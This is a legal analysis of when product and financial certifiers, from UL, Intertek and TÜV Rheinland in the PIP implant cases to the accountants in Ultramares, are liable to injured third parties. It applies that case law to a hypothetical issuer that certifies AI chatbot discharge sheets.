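Suppose a program checks the hospital's 50,000 discharge sheets a year against a table of driving warnings, and a faulty update deletes the entry for opioids. Nobody notices for three months, during which the program marks about 12,500 sheets. If one patient in ten goes home with an opioid, as many as 1,250 of those sheets could lack the warning. The issuer would have expected about six false clearances, based on the rate of one in 1,940 calculated earlier for a good checker. The issuer's insurer would have to allow for hundreds of claims from one mistake.

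The issuer could revoke the marks, but a patient with a paper sheet is unlikely to look up its serial number, so somebody would have to telephone him. The nurse could check the mark's status before handing over the sheet, but it would show as valid until the issuer discovered the fault. For a patient who has already crashed, revocation only provides some evidence that the mark was wrong.

The issuer could limit the damage if it had logged which version of the table it used for each sheet and which drugs the sheet named. It could then withdraw the 1,250 doubtful marks, leave the other 11,250 in place and give the hospital a list of patients to call. Without those records it would have to withdraw every mark, as Nikon did. If it had issued some marks without recording them, as happened at DigiNotar, it might not be able to tell the hospital whom to call.

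The date of revocation would matter in court as well. The issuer could argue that anyone who relied on a mark after that date should have checked it, although this argument would be weak against a patient with a paper sheet. If the issuer had kept printing marks after learning of the fault, the half-truth argument from *Randi W.* would be stronger, because the issuer would have known of a specific defect and not just an average miss rate. Under a term like Sectigo's, the issuer could end its liability for all 1,250 sheets by revoking the marks. A hospital negotiating a warranty should therefore make sure that it covers all reliance before revocation, even if the claim comes afterwards.

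## Product safety marks and injured buyers: Good Housekeeping, UL and Intertek

A false mark on a kitchen appliance can lead to serious burns, while a false website certificate usually leads to a loss of money or privacy. Negligence law gives wider remedies for physical injury than for lost money, so cases against product safety certifiers are the closest guide to what a patient could claim over a wrongly marked discharge sheet. There are few such cases, and in the three that most favour the injured person, the court ruled before any trial.

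Until the 1960s, a certifier could usually defend itself by pointing out that it had no contract with the person suing. *Liability of a Testing Company to Third Parties*, a law review note from about 1963, describes the leading case, in which an inspector certified second-hand rails as first-class and a later buyer found that they were not. The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected the buyer's claim in 1924 because he had no contract with the inspector. The note also quotes a brochure in which Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a large American safety laboratory, refused to "warrant or guarantee the correctness" of its findings.

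### The exploding fire extinguisher

On 27 January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a colleague's fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. Its label read "Tested 500 pounds" and had the word "Inspected" beside UL's name. Hempstead sued the manufacturer and UL. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), Judge Steel, a federal judge in Delaware, ruled on whether the claim against UL could go ahead.

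UL offered manufacturers two services. For a listing, UL tested a product against its standards and added it to a public directory if it passed. For a label, the manufacturer tested its own products and attached UL's label to those that passed, while UL's staff visited the factory to check the quality of the manufacturer's inspections. "Inspected" therefore did not necessarily mean that anyone from UL had looked at the extinguisher that exploded. Rawie (1980), in *Economics of the Product Certification Industry*, notes that certifying a product model likewise does not prove that anyone has tested a particular unit.

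UL argued that it only tested products against its standards and never approved designs. Steel called this "straining at words", since UL refused to list products that failed. The listing had also helped sell the extinguisher. The county's fire code required extinguishers in apartment buildings and let the local fire official accept a model because UL had listed it.

Steel found no decision on whether a testing company was liable for this kind of injury, so he had to predict what a Virginia court would do. He relied on the rule on negligent undertaking in section 324A of the Restatement, and concluded that UL would be liable if Hempstead proved that UL had carelessly approved a dangerous design and that this had caused his injury. He refused UL's request to end the case without a trial.

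Hempstead still had to prove that UL had been careless, which Steel had only assumed in order to decide UL's request. UL also said the manufacturer had caused the explosion by joining the metal parts badly instead of following the design. If that was true, even a perfect review of the design would not have prevented the accident.

### How section 324A works

A claim under section 324A starts with what the defendant undertook to do. The injured person must show that the defendant did it carelessly and that physical harm resulted. They must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty the client owed them, or that the harm resulted from reliance on the defendant's work.

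Steel thought UL had obviously increased the risk to Hempstead, because the risk was higher than it would have been if UL had taken care. By that comparison, almost any careless check increases the risk. A stricter court might compare the careless check with no check at all. The patient would then have to show that the mark itself had increased the risk, perhaps because it led the hospital to stop paying a pharmacist to read the sheets.

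The patient could argue instead that the issuer had taken over part of the hospital's duty to be careful with the instructions it gives patients. He would then not need to show that he or anyone else had paid attention to the mark.

He could call the nurse as a witness to show reliance, because she was acting for the hospital when she relied on the mark and handed over the sheet without reading it.

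### The slippery shoes

On 30 March 1966 a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The shoes and their box carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst Corporation magazine. Hearst told readers it satisfied itself that products advertised in the magazine were "good ones". Hanberry said she had bought the shoes because of the seal, and alleged that Hearst had tested them carelessly or not at all.

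A trial court dismissed Hanberry's claims against Hearst, but in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), Judge Ault of the California Court of Appeal revived her claim for negligent misrepresentation. He reasoned that Hearst had in effect lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, so it owed ordinary care to the shoppers it was trying to persuade. He held that the Good Housekeeping seal implied that Hearst had taken reasonable steps to examine the product independently, with some expertise, and had found it satisfactory.

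Hearst replied that "good ones" was only an opinion. Ault rejected this because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested party with special knowledge, and someone in that position can be liable for careless opinions as well as careless statements of fact. This gives issuers one less reason to prefer a vague mark. A seller who calls a product "excellent" may only be praising it, but a patient could fairly expect an independent checker to have done some kind of examination before calling an output "compliant".

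The seal also promised a replacement or refund for defective products. Hearst argued that this promise limited its liability, but Ault held that a contractual promise of a refund did not do so for an injury caused by negligence. By the same reasoning, an issuer could not expect to settle the patient's claim for a broken arm by refunding the price of the check.

Ault refused to let Hanberry sue for breach of warranty or under strict liability. The seal implied at most that Hearst had examined samples. Under either theory, Hearst would have had to pay even if the design was good and only her pair was defective. Ault thought the businesses that make and supply a product should bear that liability, not an endorser that does not claim to have tested each item.

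The issuer of an output certificate claims that someone or something checked that particular item, so it could not use Hearst's argument about samples. It could still say that it did not make or supply the discharge sheet. It is unclear which point would matter more to a court.

Later California judges have read *Hanberry* narrowly. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called it the state's only reported decision holding a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine, and dismissed the claim against Seventeen. By analogy, an online shop that only advertised the hospital's chatbot would face less risk of liability than the company that put its own mark on the sheets.

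### The pressure cooker

In February 2020 Chayna Drapeau of New Hampshire bought an electric pressure cooker from a catalogue. Eighteen months later she was making a stew with her eight-year-old son when the lid came off before the pressure had fully dropped. The scalding liquid severely burned them both. The family sued several companies, including Intertek, a testing company that was part of a group hired to test, inspect and certify the cooker.

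They brought five kinds of claim against Intertek, not counting the husband's related claim. In *Drapeau v. Bluestem Brands, Inc* (2025), Judge Barbadoro of the federal district court in New Hampshire allowed only one of the five, negligence, to continue.

| Claim against Intertek | Result in April 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Survived | The family had alleged enough under section 324A |
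| Strict product liability | Dismissed | The family conceded it |
| Express warranty | Dismissed | The family conceded it |
| Implied warranty | Dismissed | The family conceded it |
| Consumer protection | Dismissed | The complaint did not connect Intertek to any misleading statement |

Intertek argued that the family had not shown that Intertek's contract required it to test the cooker against industry standards. Barbadoro held that it was enough, at this stage, to allege that other defendants had hired Intertek for "testing, inspection, and/or certification". From that he could infer that Intertek should have known its work was necessary to protect people who used the cooker.

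Intertek also argued that the family had relied on the wrong standard, UL 136, which covers certain pressure cookers. It said that only UL 1026 applied, which covers electric cooking appliances but does not specifically mention pressure cookers. Barbadoro held that this was a question of fact, which he could not decide on a motion to dismiss. The same dispute could easily arise over "checked, compliant", because it does not name a rule.

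The consumer-protection claim required a deceptive statement about the cooker's standard or quality. The family pointed to unspecified statements about safety and performance that came with the product but did not allege that Intertek was responsible for any of them. An issuer whose own name appears on a discharge sheet could not easily argue that the statements there were someone else's.

Barbadoro was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed that the claimant's factual allegations were true and asked whether they would support a claim. He did not find that Intertek had been careless, or even that it had tested this model. He dismissed the conceded claims without analysing them, so his ruling does not establish that a laboratory can never be liable under a warranty. There appears to be no later published ruling on whether Intertek was at fault.

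### Screening that a company chooses to do

Amazon has faced similar claims over products that other companies sell on its site. Randy Richards bought an electric bicycle there in 2024, and it caught fire in his living room. Amazon's rules rejected lithium-ion batteries above 300 watt-hours for use in the United States, but the listing gave this battery's capacity as 432 watt-hours. In July 2026 the federal district court for the Middle District of Louisiana let the family's negligent undertaking claim continue in *Richards v. Amazon.com Sales, Inc* (2026). The family had alleged that Amazon promised to monitor safety documents and remove unsafe products, and that they relied on it to do so.

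The court also set out limits on such claims in Louisiana. Showing a general concern for safety is not enough to create a duty. Inspections or recommendations are also not enough if they are not mandatory and the inspector has no power to fix the problem. An issuer whose software stops the hospital from printing a non-compliant sheet would therefore be easier to sue than one that supplies a score the hospital can ignore.

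The rule still seems to apply when a company's checks are automated. The law firm White and Williams, in *Negligent Undertaking Claim Against Amazon May Succeed*, quotes Amazon's statement that its tools review hundreds of millions of products every few minutes. Advertising like this could help an injured customer show what Amazon had undertaken to do. An issuer that advertises that it checks every sheet before it reaches a patient would give the patient similar evidence.

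### A risk that UL had not agreed to check

Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years, and some of them contained asbestos. He died in 1999 with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. His heirs sued UL, alleging that it had certified the appliances as safe. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), Justice Fybel of the California Court of Appeal upheld a judgment for UL.

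UL presented evidence that it tested small appliances for fire, electric shock and hazards such as sharp edges, and that it had never tested them for the medical risks of asbestos or stated that they were free of those risks. The heirs showed that some UL standards allowed asbestos insulation and that UL referred on its website to testing for "public safety". Fybel held that neither fact showed that UL had undertaken to protect repairers from cancer. He therefore did not need to consider increased risk, assumed duty or reliance.

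The heirs also relied on testimony that UL's representatives gave to Congress in 1979. The representatives said that a "listed" product was one UL had investigated for "all foreseeable hazards", while a "classified" product was one it had checked only for hazards it named. They also said that UL had no in-house medical knowledge and added a disclaimer where toxicity was beyond its expertise. Fybel read the testimony as a whole and found that UL had certified only against hazards such as fire, shock and sharp parts.

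He distinguished *Hempstead* because an exploding extinguisher was the kind of danger UL had undertaken to prevent. California's Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998). Dow Chemical had tested the toxicity of silicone before anyone used it in breast implants. The court held that these tests did not make the company responsible for the safety of implants that another company later made from silicone. Likewise, a laboratory that once tested the language model behind the hospital's chatbot would not, by that test alone, have vouched for this patient's sheet.

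A certifier's undertaking can also continue after it has issued its mark. Fybel describes *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group* (1994), in which a plumbing association had approved a plastic pipe. After tests proved the pipe substandard, the association took eight months to remove it from its directory, and did so only because the manufacturer had not paid its fees. About a month after the tests, a builder bought some of the pipe, which later deteriorated and damaged an apartment complex. The court held that the association had undertaken both to inspect manufacturers and to remove those that did not meet its standards. If the issuer of the hospital's marks learned that its table of driving warnings had lost the entry for opioids, it could be liable for leaving the existing marks in place.

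### What "UL listed" promises

Salvatore Badalamenti bought a burglar and fire alarm whose packaging said "UL Listed". He came to believe it did not meet UL's standards and sued the manufacturers, Resideo and Honeywell, but not UL. He was not injured, but said he would not have bought the alarm if he had known. In *Badalamenti v. Resideo Technologies, Inc.*, decided in November 2024, the federal district court in New Jersey dismissed his claims for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of express warranty. Each claim required a false statement, and UL had in fact listed the alarm.

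Badalamenti argued that "UL Listed" also promised that the alarm met the standards behind the listing. This is a natural reading, since few buyers care whether a product appears in a directory except as evidence that it is safe. Steel had read a listing similarly in *Hempstead*, treating it as UL's approval of the design. New Jersey's highest court had not ruled on the question, so the judge had to predict how it would rule.

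The judge relied partly on decisions under the laws of six other states, which all supported his conclusion, and he found no contrary decision. In one, a manufacturer had truthfully described its light switches as UL listed, and the court held that this was not a promise that the switches met UL's requirements. Another concerned a hospital that had called itself a certified trauma centre.

His other main reason was to protect UL's independence. New Jersey's safety rules require a UL listing for many products, from smoke alarms to parts of school buses. If manufacturers had to pay for UL's mistakes, they would want more say in its decisions. He added that tort law normally makes people pay only for their own faults. Buyers could still sue a manufacturer over a defective product.

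The judge left open the possibility of a different result if a manufacturer had deceived UL, colluded with it or submitted a product that it believed would fail in the hope that UL would miss the problem. Similar misconduct could occur in AI certification, where a hospital or chatbot vendor might supply the records that an issuer checks. If the vendor knew that its records omitted opioid prescriptions, it would have trouble using the issuer's independence as a defense.

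The ruling protects the company that displays a mark, but the argument about independence does not protect the certifier. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, had already raised this point in *Dzielak v. Whirlpool Corporation* (2023), a case about washing machines with the government's Energy Star logo. It suggested that a buyer harmed by an improper certification might be able to sue the mark's owner instead of the company using it, but it did not have to settle the question.

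Lawyers at Wilson Elser, a firm that defends companies, wrote in the National Law Review that the manufacturers in *Badalamenti* would have lost this point if the alarm's packaging had been labelled "compliant with UL standards". The mark on the discharge sheet uses the word "compliant", so a hospital that prints it without explanation may be promising that the sheet meets the rule. "Checked by", followed by the issuer's name, would be closer to "UL Listed".

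### What the patient would have to prove

The patient's best claim against the issuer would probably be negligent undertaking. He would first have to show that the issuer had agreed to check the driving advice. The table shows how the mark's wording might affect this part of his case, assuming the contract and advertising do not contradict the mark.

| Words on the sheet | What the issuer appears to have taken on | Likely effect on the patient's claim |
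|---|---|---|
| "Passed toxicity filter" | A search for abusive language | It probably fails, as in *Dekens* |
| "Drug doses checked, driving advice not checked" | A check of the doses only | It almost certainly fails |
| "Checked, compliant" | Unclear | It may survive dismissal, with the scope left for the evidence to settle |
| "Driving warnings checked against drug labels" | The check that went wrong | He can easily prove the scope |
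| "Safe for this patient" | Everything on the sheet that could hurt him | He can prove the scope and may also have a claim for misrepresentation |

An issuer can thus protect itself better by stating what it did not check than by trying, as Hearst did, to cap what it will pay. Such a statement would also help the nurse, who would know which parts of the sheet she still had to read. Rawie reports that in 1978 the FTC proposed a rule requiring every certifier to give buyers certain information with its seal.

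Next, the patient would have to prove that the issuer was careless, meaning that a reasonable issuer would have done better. The wrong advice on his sheet would not be enough, because even the good checker described earlier misses 5% of the sheets that break the rule. He might show, for example, that the issuer never tested its checker on opioid prescriptions or ignored complaints from other hospitals. Most of that evidence would be in the issuer's files. A ruling like *Drapeau* therefore helps a claimant, because a claim that survives dismissal normally gives him the right to demand documents.

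He would also have to show that the carelessness caused the crash. The issuer might argue that he would have driven whatever was on the sheet, or that the nurse would have handed it over even without a mark. He could rebut the second argument if hospital records showed that staff read every unmarked sheet.

The cyclist's claim would be harder, but *Hempstead* and *Drapeau* would help him somewhat. Hempstead was not operating the extinguisher, Drapeau's son had not bought the cooker, and neither judge required the injured person to have read a label. But both were standing next to the certified product when it failed. The cyclist was hurt on a public road by a man who had followed bad advice, so he would have to persuade a court that the issuer should have recognised that its check protected other road users. He would have a better chance if the issuer had stated on the mark that it had checked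 the driving warnings, which are meant partly to protect people like him.

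## TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Most of the American rulings on injured buyers came before anyone had proved that the certifier was careless. French courts have found that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group, was careless even though its client was deceiving it. The client was Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, and thousands of women with PIP implants have sued TÜV Rheinland.

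This history comes from the main judgment, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. According to criminal investigators, PIP began filling implants in October 2002 with an unapproved silicone gel instead of the approved gel from the American company Nusil. The French regulator found the substitution when it inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. The unapproved gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the French health ministry and several foreign authorities advised women to have them removed. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March, which left TÜV Rheinland as an obvious company to sue.

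### What TÜV Rheinland had certified

TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, an organisation authorised under EU law to assess whether products meet EU safety rules. PIP needed TÜV Rheinland's approval to put the CE marking on its implants, and it could not legally sell them without the marking. A manufacturer uses the CE marking to declare that a product complies with EU rules.

The approval covered PIP's system for controlling design, manufacture and final inspection. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file, which named the Nusil gel, and certified the design in March 2004. Both were system certificates, and neither meant that anyone had opened an implant to check its contents.

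A patient could easily think the mark meant more than that. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second judgment given the same day, accepted that the CE marking is meant to assure people that manufacture has been strictly checked, and that users trust it for that reason, even outside the EU. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) responds that the company's job under the rules was to verify PIP's procedures and "not to test the final products". A hospital could face the same problem with its chatbot if an auditor approved the vendor's procedures and the model named in its file, and the vendor then quietly switched to a cheaper model.

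### *Schmitt*: no general duty to search

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required of a notified body. According to the facts the German court supplied, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records or ordered an examination of the implants.

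The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), which lawyers call *Schmitt*, held that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The directive required the body to inspect the factory before approving the quality system and periodically afterwards. It also allowed unannounced visits and tests.

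The court did limit the notified body's discretion. The directive also required the body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and failed to correct the problem. The court reasoned that this duty would be "a dead letter" if the body were free to do nothing when there was evidence that a device might not comply. A notified body must therefore be alert, and once there is such evidence, it must take all necessary steps to meet its obligations.

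The judgment does not explain what counts as evidence, or whether evidence counts if the notified body had it but failed to notice it. Much of the later French litigation depended on those points.

Schmitt also needed a right to damages. The court agreed that a notified body's work is meant to protect the device's end users, but held that this did not entitle them to compensation from the notified body. The directive had no rule on such compensation, and its requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance was not enough to imply one. National law would govern these claims, provided that it treated them no worse than similar domestic claims and did not make them practically impossible to bring.

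### Twenty thousand implants and no gel

French courts had by then disagreed about TÜV Rheinland. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon ordered it and its French subsidiary to make provisional payments of €3,400 to each of 1,700 claimants, about €5.8 million, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault. The newspaper reported that the women then technically had to repay the money, but that people close to TÜV said it had not decided whether to ask for it. The Cour de cassation quashed the appeal court's ruling in 2018.

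In February 2021 the same appeal court, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, held TÜV Rheinland liable in cases brought by other claimants. The court's press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), calls this the first such decision by an appeal court. TÜV Rheinland appealed, and the Cour de cassation ruled on 25 May 2023.

The case against TÜV Rheinland depended on comparing PIP's purchases of Nusil gel with its implant production. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, yet that year it made about 20,000 implants of the model that was supposed to contain the gel. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but did not falsify the entries for Nusil, so the shortage was still visible in the records.

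TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked PIP's purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Certifiers from the group told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that the mismatch was "une anomalie évidente" (an obvious anomaly) that justified an unannounced visit. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed them. The auditors could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

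TÜV Rheinland made the serious objection that no notified body had to analyse a manufacturer's books in such detail without a reason for suspicion. Under *Schmitt*, it had to examine the books only if it already had evidence of a problem, but here the evidence was in the books. To find it, an auditor would have had to pick one gel out of a long list of materials, calculate how much of it the implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders.

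For a whole year, PIP bought none of the gel it needed. This argument would be stronger if it had bought, say, 80%. A stockpile is an unlikely explanation because purchases had already been falling for two years. The auditors also already had the purchasing records, so they could have noticed the problem without a new search.

The lower courts had also relied on other warnings, including an earlier suspension of PIP's silicone implants and reports of ruptures. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody was required to send it those reports, and that the rupture rate, about 0.04%, was in line with other makers' until late 2009. The Cour de cassation did not need to resolve this dispute, because the purchasing records were enough to decide the case. So it remains unclear how closely a certifier has to follow complaints sent to others.

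In the second case, which came from the Paris appeal court, the Cour de cassation did, however, accept that complaints and defects the auditors had recorded themselves were warning signs. The auditors had repeatedly noted serious departures from the approved system in sterilisation, incident reporting and complaint handling. Auditors from the French subsidiary had played down these problems and recommended keeping the certification, while their company grew steadily closer to PIP.

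The subsidiary argued that it was just a subcontractor, so only the notified body was responsible for the certificates. It lost because its own auditors had taken part in the checks and missed the same anomaly. A company that runs a checker for an issuer, without putting its own name on the mark, might face a similar claim.

### When the fault began to matter

TÜV Rheinland did win one important point. The Aix court had ordered it to compensate claimants on the basis that its failures had let PIP mark these implants from April 2001 to March 2010. But the court had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have spotted the anomaly during their audit on 24 to 26 November 2004. A mistake in November 2004 could not have allowed PIP to mark an implant in 2001. The Cour de cassation treated this contradiction as a failure to give reasons. It left the finding of fault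 in place but quashed the order for compensation and sent that part of the case to the appeal court in Lyon.

The table applies this reasoning to the Aix court's own dates.

| When PIP made the implant | Gel inside | Could an alert auditor in November 2004 have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 to late 2002 | Approved, as far as investigators found | No, the fraud had not begun |
| Late 2002 to November 2004 | Often unapproved | Only if no surgeon had fitted it yet |
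| After November 2004 | Often unapproved | Yes, once a surprise visit had stopped production |

The middle row could cause difficulty. If PIP made an implant in 2003 and a surgeon fitted it in 2005, the patient probably would not have received it if someone had discovered the fraud in between. The Cour de cassation did not discuss this situation.

The Paris appeal court had made the opposite mistake. It limited TÜV Rheinland's liability to the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, even though it had also found that PIP's recorded purchases were too low before that period, and nil in 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory as well, in a claim by one of PIP's distributors. Anyone whose implants date from the 21 months between the audit of November 2004 and September 2006 has a lot to gain from the earlier date.

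The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence rejected claims from 6,205 women, nearly a third of the total, because their documents did not show that they had the implant model TÜV Rheinland had certified. It accepted claims from 13,456 others and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million altogether, while medical experts assessed the rest of their losses.

Compensation for anxiety matters here because many of the women had no symptoms. In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation accepted that women with the unapproved gel had suffered this harm even if doctors found nothing wrong, since they faced uncertainty, earlier ruptures and a risk of complications. French law has since become more generous. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a February 2026 ruling that people exposed to a product need only know of the high risk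 of serious illness and do not have to prove that they live in a state of anxiety. Compensation for anxiety would not help most patients with a wrong discharge sheet, because someone who drove on opioids for two weeks and got home safely each time has no continuing risk to worry about.

The litigation is not over, as far as public records show. According to Chambers, the Cour de cassation ruled again in January and June 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect. TÜV Rheinland pointed out in 2023 that any decision by the court in Lyon could go back to the Cour de cassation. There appears to be no published judgment from Lyon, more than sixteen years after the regulator's inspection.

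### Why Schmitt lost in Germany

Schmitt's own case went back to Germany, where the appeal court had found no fault because regular announced visits were enough when there was no suspicion. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed her appeal in June 2017. Its final ruling, *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), concerns how far a notified body must test products.

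A health insurer had more success three years later. It had paid for further operations on 26 women with PIP implants and claimed €50,287.15 from TÜV Rheinland. The lower courts held that a notified body owed patients no duty, so they never considered whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) overturned their decision and sent the case back to the court in Nuremberg.

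The insurer had argued first that TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP also protected patients. German law sometimes lets an outsider claim under a contract, but the Bundesgerichtshof rejected the argument here. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland to get its implants onto the market, and the patients had no direct contact with the certification work. The court contrasted this with expert reports that a client orders to show to someone else. A mark printed on a patient's discharge sheet looks more like one of those reports, so a German patient might have a better contractual argument than the women with PIP implants had.

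On the insurer's second argument, the court held that patients could sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. German law allows damages when someone breaks a statute meant to protect others, and the court decided that the rules on notified bodies were meant to protect patients. The insurer still had to prove that TÜV Rheinland had broken those rules.

German and French law are therefore closer than the results suggest. Much of the difference may come from the evidence. According to the facts sent to Luxembourg in Schmitt's case, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records, while the French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department for years. If a certifier has no general duty to inspect business records but is liable for inspecting them carelessly, its lawyers may advise it not to inspect them at all. The French judges reduced this risk a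 little by noting that checking supplies was a normal early step in an audit, which suggests that a certifier could not safely skip it.

### TÜV Rheinland as a victim

TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it, and the criminal courts agreed. A court in Marseille convicted PIP and its managers in 2013 and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of their victims, a finding that became final in 2018. PIP had given the auditors extensive paperwork meant to show that it used the declared gel. TÜV Rheinland suspended its certificates as soon as the fraud came out.

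This is a good defence to some of the accusations. Before each announced visit, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid every trace of the other one, so an auditor would have seen nothing wrong in the factory. But a victim of fraud can also be careless. Although PIP lied about which gel it was using, it left an accurate record of the approved gel it wasn't buying. An auditor deceived by a forged invoice has a much better excuse than one who was shown a true record and didn't see what it meant.

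### Warning signs in a checker's logs

The rulings suggest that an issuer of output certificates can trust what its client supplies until the issuer has evidence that something may be wrong, but must then investigate without relying on the client's word. The issuer should be treated as having any evidence it would have found by doing its promised checks properly. The PIP judgments interpret a directive on medical devices, and most issuers of output certificates would not be notified bodies, although the EU's AI Act gives such bodies a role in assessing some AI systems. But a court could use the same reasoning to decide whether an ordinary issuer took reasonable care.

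Suppose the hospital's software sends each patient's drug list to the program that checks sheets against a table of driving warnings. On 1 March a software update leaves opioids off the lists. The checker then passes sheets that lack the driving warning for patients taking opioids, because their lists no longer show the drugs.

With one patient in ten on an opioid, as before, and patients leaving in random order, the chance of seeing 100 drug lists in a row without one is

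0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027

or about 1 in 38,000. The hospital prints about 137 sheets a day, so by the end of the first day the issuer's log would contain an anomaly as obvious as a year without gel. The issuer could not complain, as TÜV Rheinland did, that finding it meant sorting through years of orders for other materials. A program could count the opioids every evening.

Other events in the PIP case also have likely counterparts in a log.

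| What happened at PIP | What a checker's log might show |
|---|---|
| It bought no approved gel but kept making implants | The drug lists contain no opioids, though surgeons are still operating |
| It changed production before each announced audit | Records sent for a scheduled review have far fewer errors than the everyday ones |
| It deleted purchases of unapproved gel | Sheets fail, then pass minutes later after someone removes a drug from the record |
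| Auditors noted repeated problems and played them down | The issuer's staff keep dismissing the same alert |

Some of these have innocent explanations. A doctor may remove a drug because the patient never took it. If this happens forty times in a week, always with opioids, the issuer should ask someone other than the people who sent the records why. The hospital pharmacy's dispensing records would serve the same purpose as a call to Nusil. Until it has an answer, the issuer should withhold its mark from the affected sheets. Since the PIP case, the European Commission has recommended unannounced audits for notified bodies. The issuer can do something similar by comparing a few drug lists with the pharmacy's records each week, on days the client cannot predict.

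The log would help settle the question of dates, which has occupied the French courts for years. If a patient went home on the morning of 1 March, the pattern was not yet visible, so the issuer's failure to notice it did not cause his crash. A patient who went home on 15 March has a much better claim, because a careful issuer would have stopped marking such sheets about two weeks earlier. If each mark had a serial number, he could also prove that the issuer had certified his sheet, which 6,205 women could not do for their implants.

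An issuer might respond by keeping as few logs as possible, since the logs it could use to find a fault could also be used against it in court. The hospital can prevent this with a contract that requires the issuer to compare the drug lists with the pharmacy's records every day, report any large gap within hours and keep the results for as long as a patient could sue.

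## Certificates relied on for money: weighers, accountants and rating agencies

The women with PIP implants had suffered a physical injury or had reason to fear one. A person who loses only money because of a false certificate can fail at the outset, because a court may hold that the certifier owed them no duty of care. American courts still start from two judgments by Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court. He made a firm that weighed beans pay the buyer for its mistake, but he refused to make accountants pay a lender for mere carelessness.

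### One lot of beans and 32 balance sheets

In 1918 Glanzer Brothers bought 905 bags of beans, priced by weight. The seller hired public weighers, told them who the buyers were, and paid them. The weighers certified 228,380 pounds and sent the buyers a copy. The buyers paid, tried to resell the beans and found them 11,854 pounds short, or about 5%, which meant they had overpaid by $1,261.26.

In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), Cardozo held that the weighers owed the buyers a duty of care even though the seller had ordered the certificate. The weighers knew that the buyers' use of it was the "end and aim of the transaction". He compared them to a surgeon who sets a child's arm badly and is liable to the child although the father pays the bill.

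In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, which Cardozo decided in 1931, accountants had certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern, a rubber importer, had a net worth of about $1.07 million when the company was in fact insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 numbered copies. They knew Stern would show them to banks, creditors and others, but didn't know which ones or for which deals. Ultramares, a finance company, required a certified balance sheet before it would lend. It received one of the copies, lent Stern money and lost some of it when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32 for negligence.

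Cardozo accepted that the audit had been careless. One of Stern's employees had written $706,843.07 of invented sales into the ledger by hand, just below the total a junior accountant had worked out. The junior included the figure and left checking it for later, and it seems nobody ever did. Cardozo's court still threw out the award for negligence. Otherwise, he wrote, a slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

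He also doubted that a businessman who gets a certificate without paying for it expects more than honesty. That doubt fits poorly with the facts, since Ultramares had refused to lend without a certificate. His worry about the number of possible claimants has held up better, and Massachusetts's highest court quoted it in the ruling on auditors reprinted in *Economic Harm*.

Ultramares also claimed fraud, and Cardozo ordered a new trial on that claim. The accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books, and had given an opinion that it presented a true view of its finances. A jury could find fraud if they claimed to know that the balance sheet agreed with the books when they didn't know, even if they believed it did. Their duty not to commit fraud extended to everyone to whom Stern might be expected to show the certificate.

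The accountants said they had tested a sample of about 200 invoices, but did not say that it included any of the 17 invoices behind the invented sales. Cardozo thought sampling was probably good enough for ordinary entries, but not for an entry that nobody had traced to the underlying records. The same court, the New York Court of Appeals, added in *State Street Trust Co. v. Ernst*, a 1938 case about another insolvent company, that accountants could also be liable to strangers for an opinion based on very flimsy grounds.

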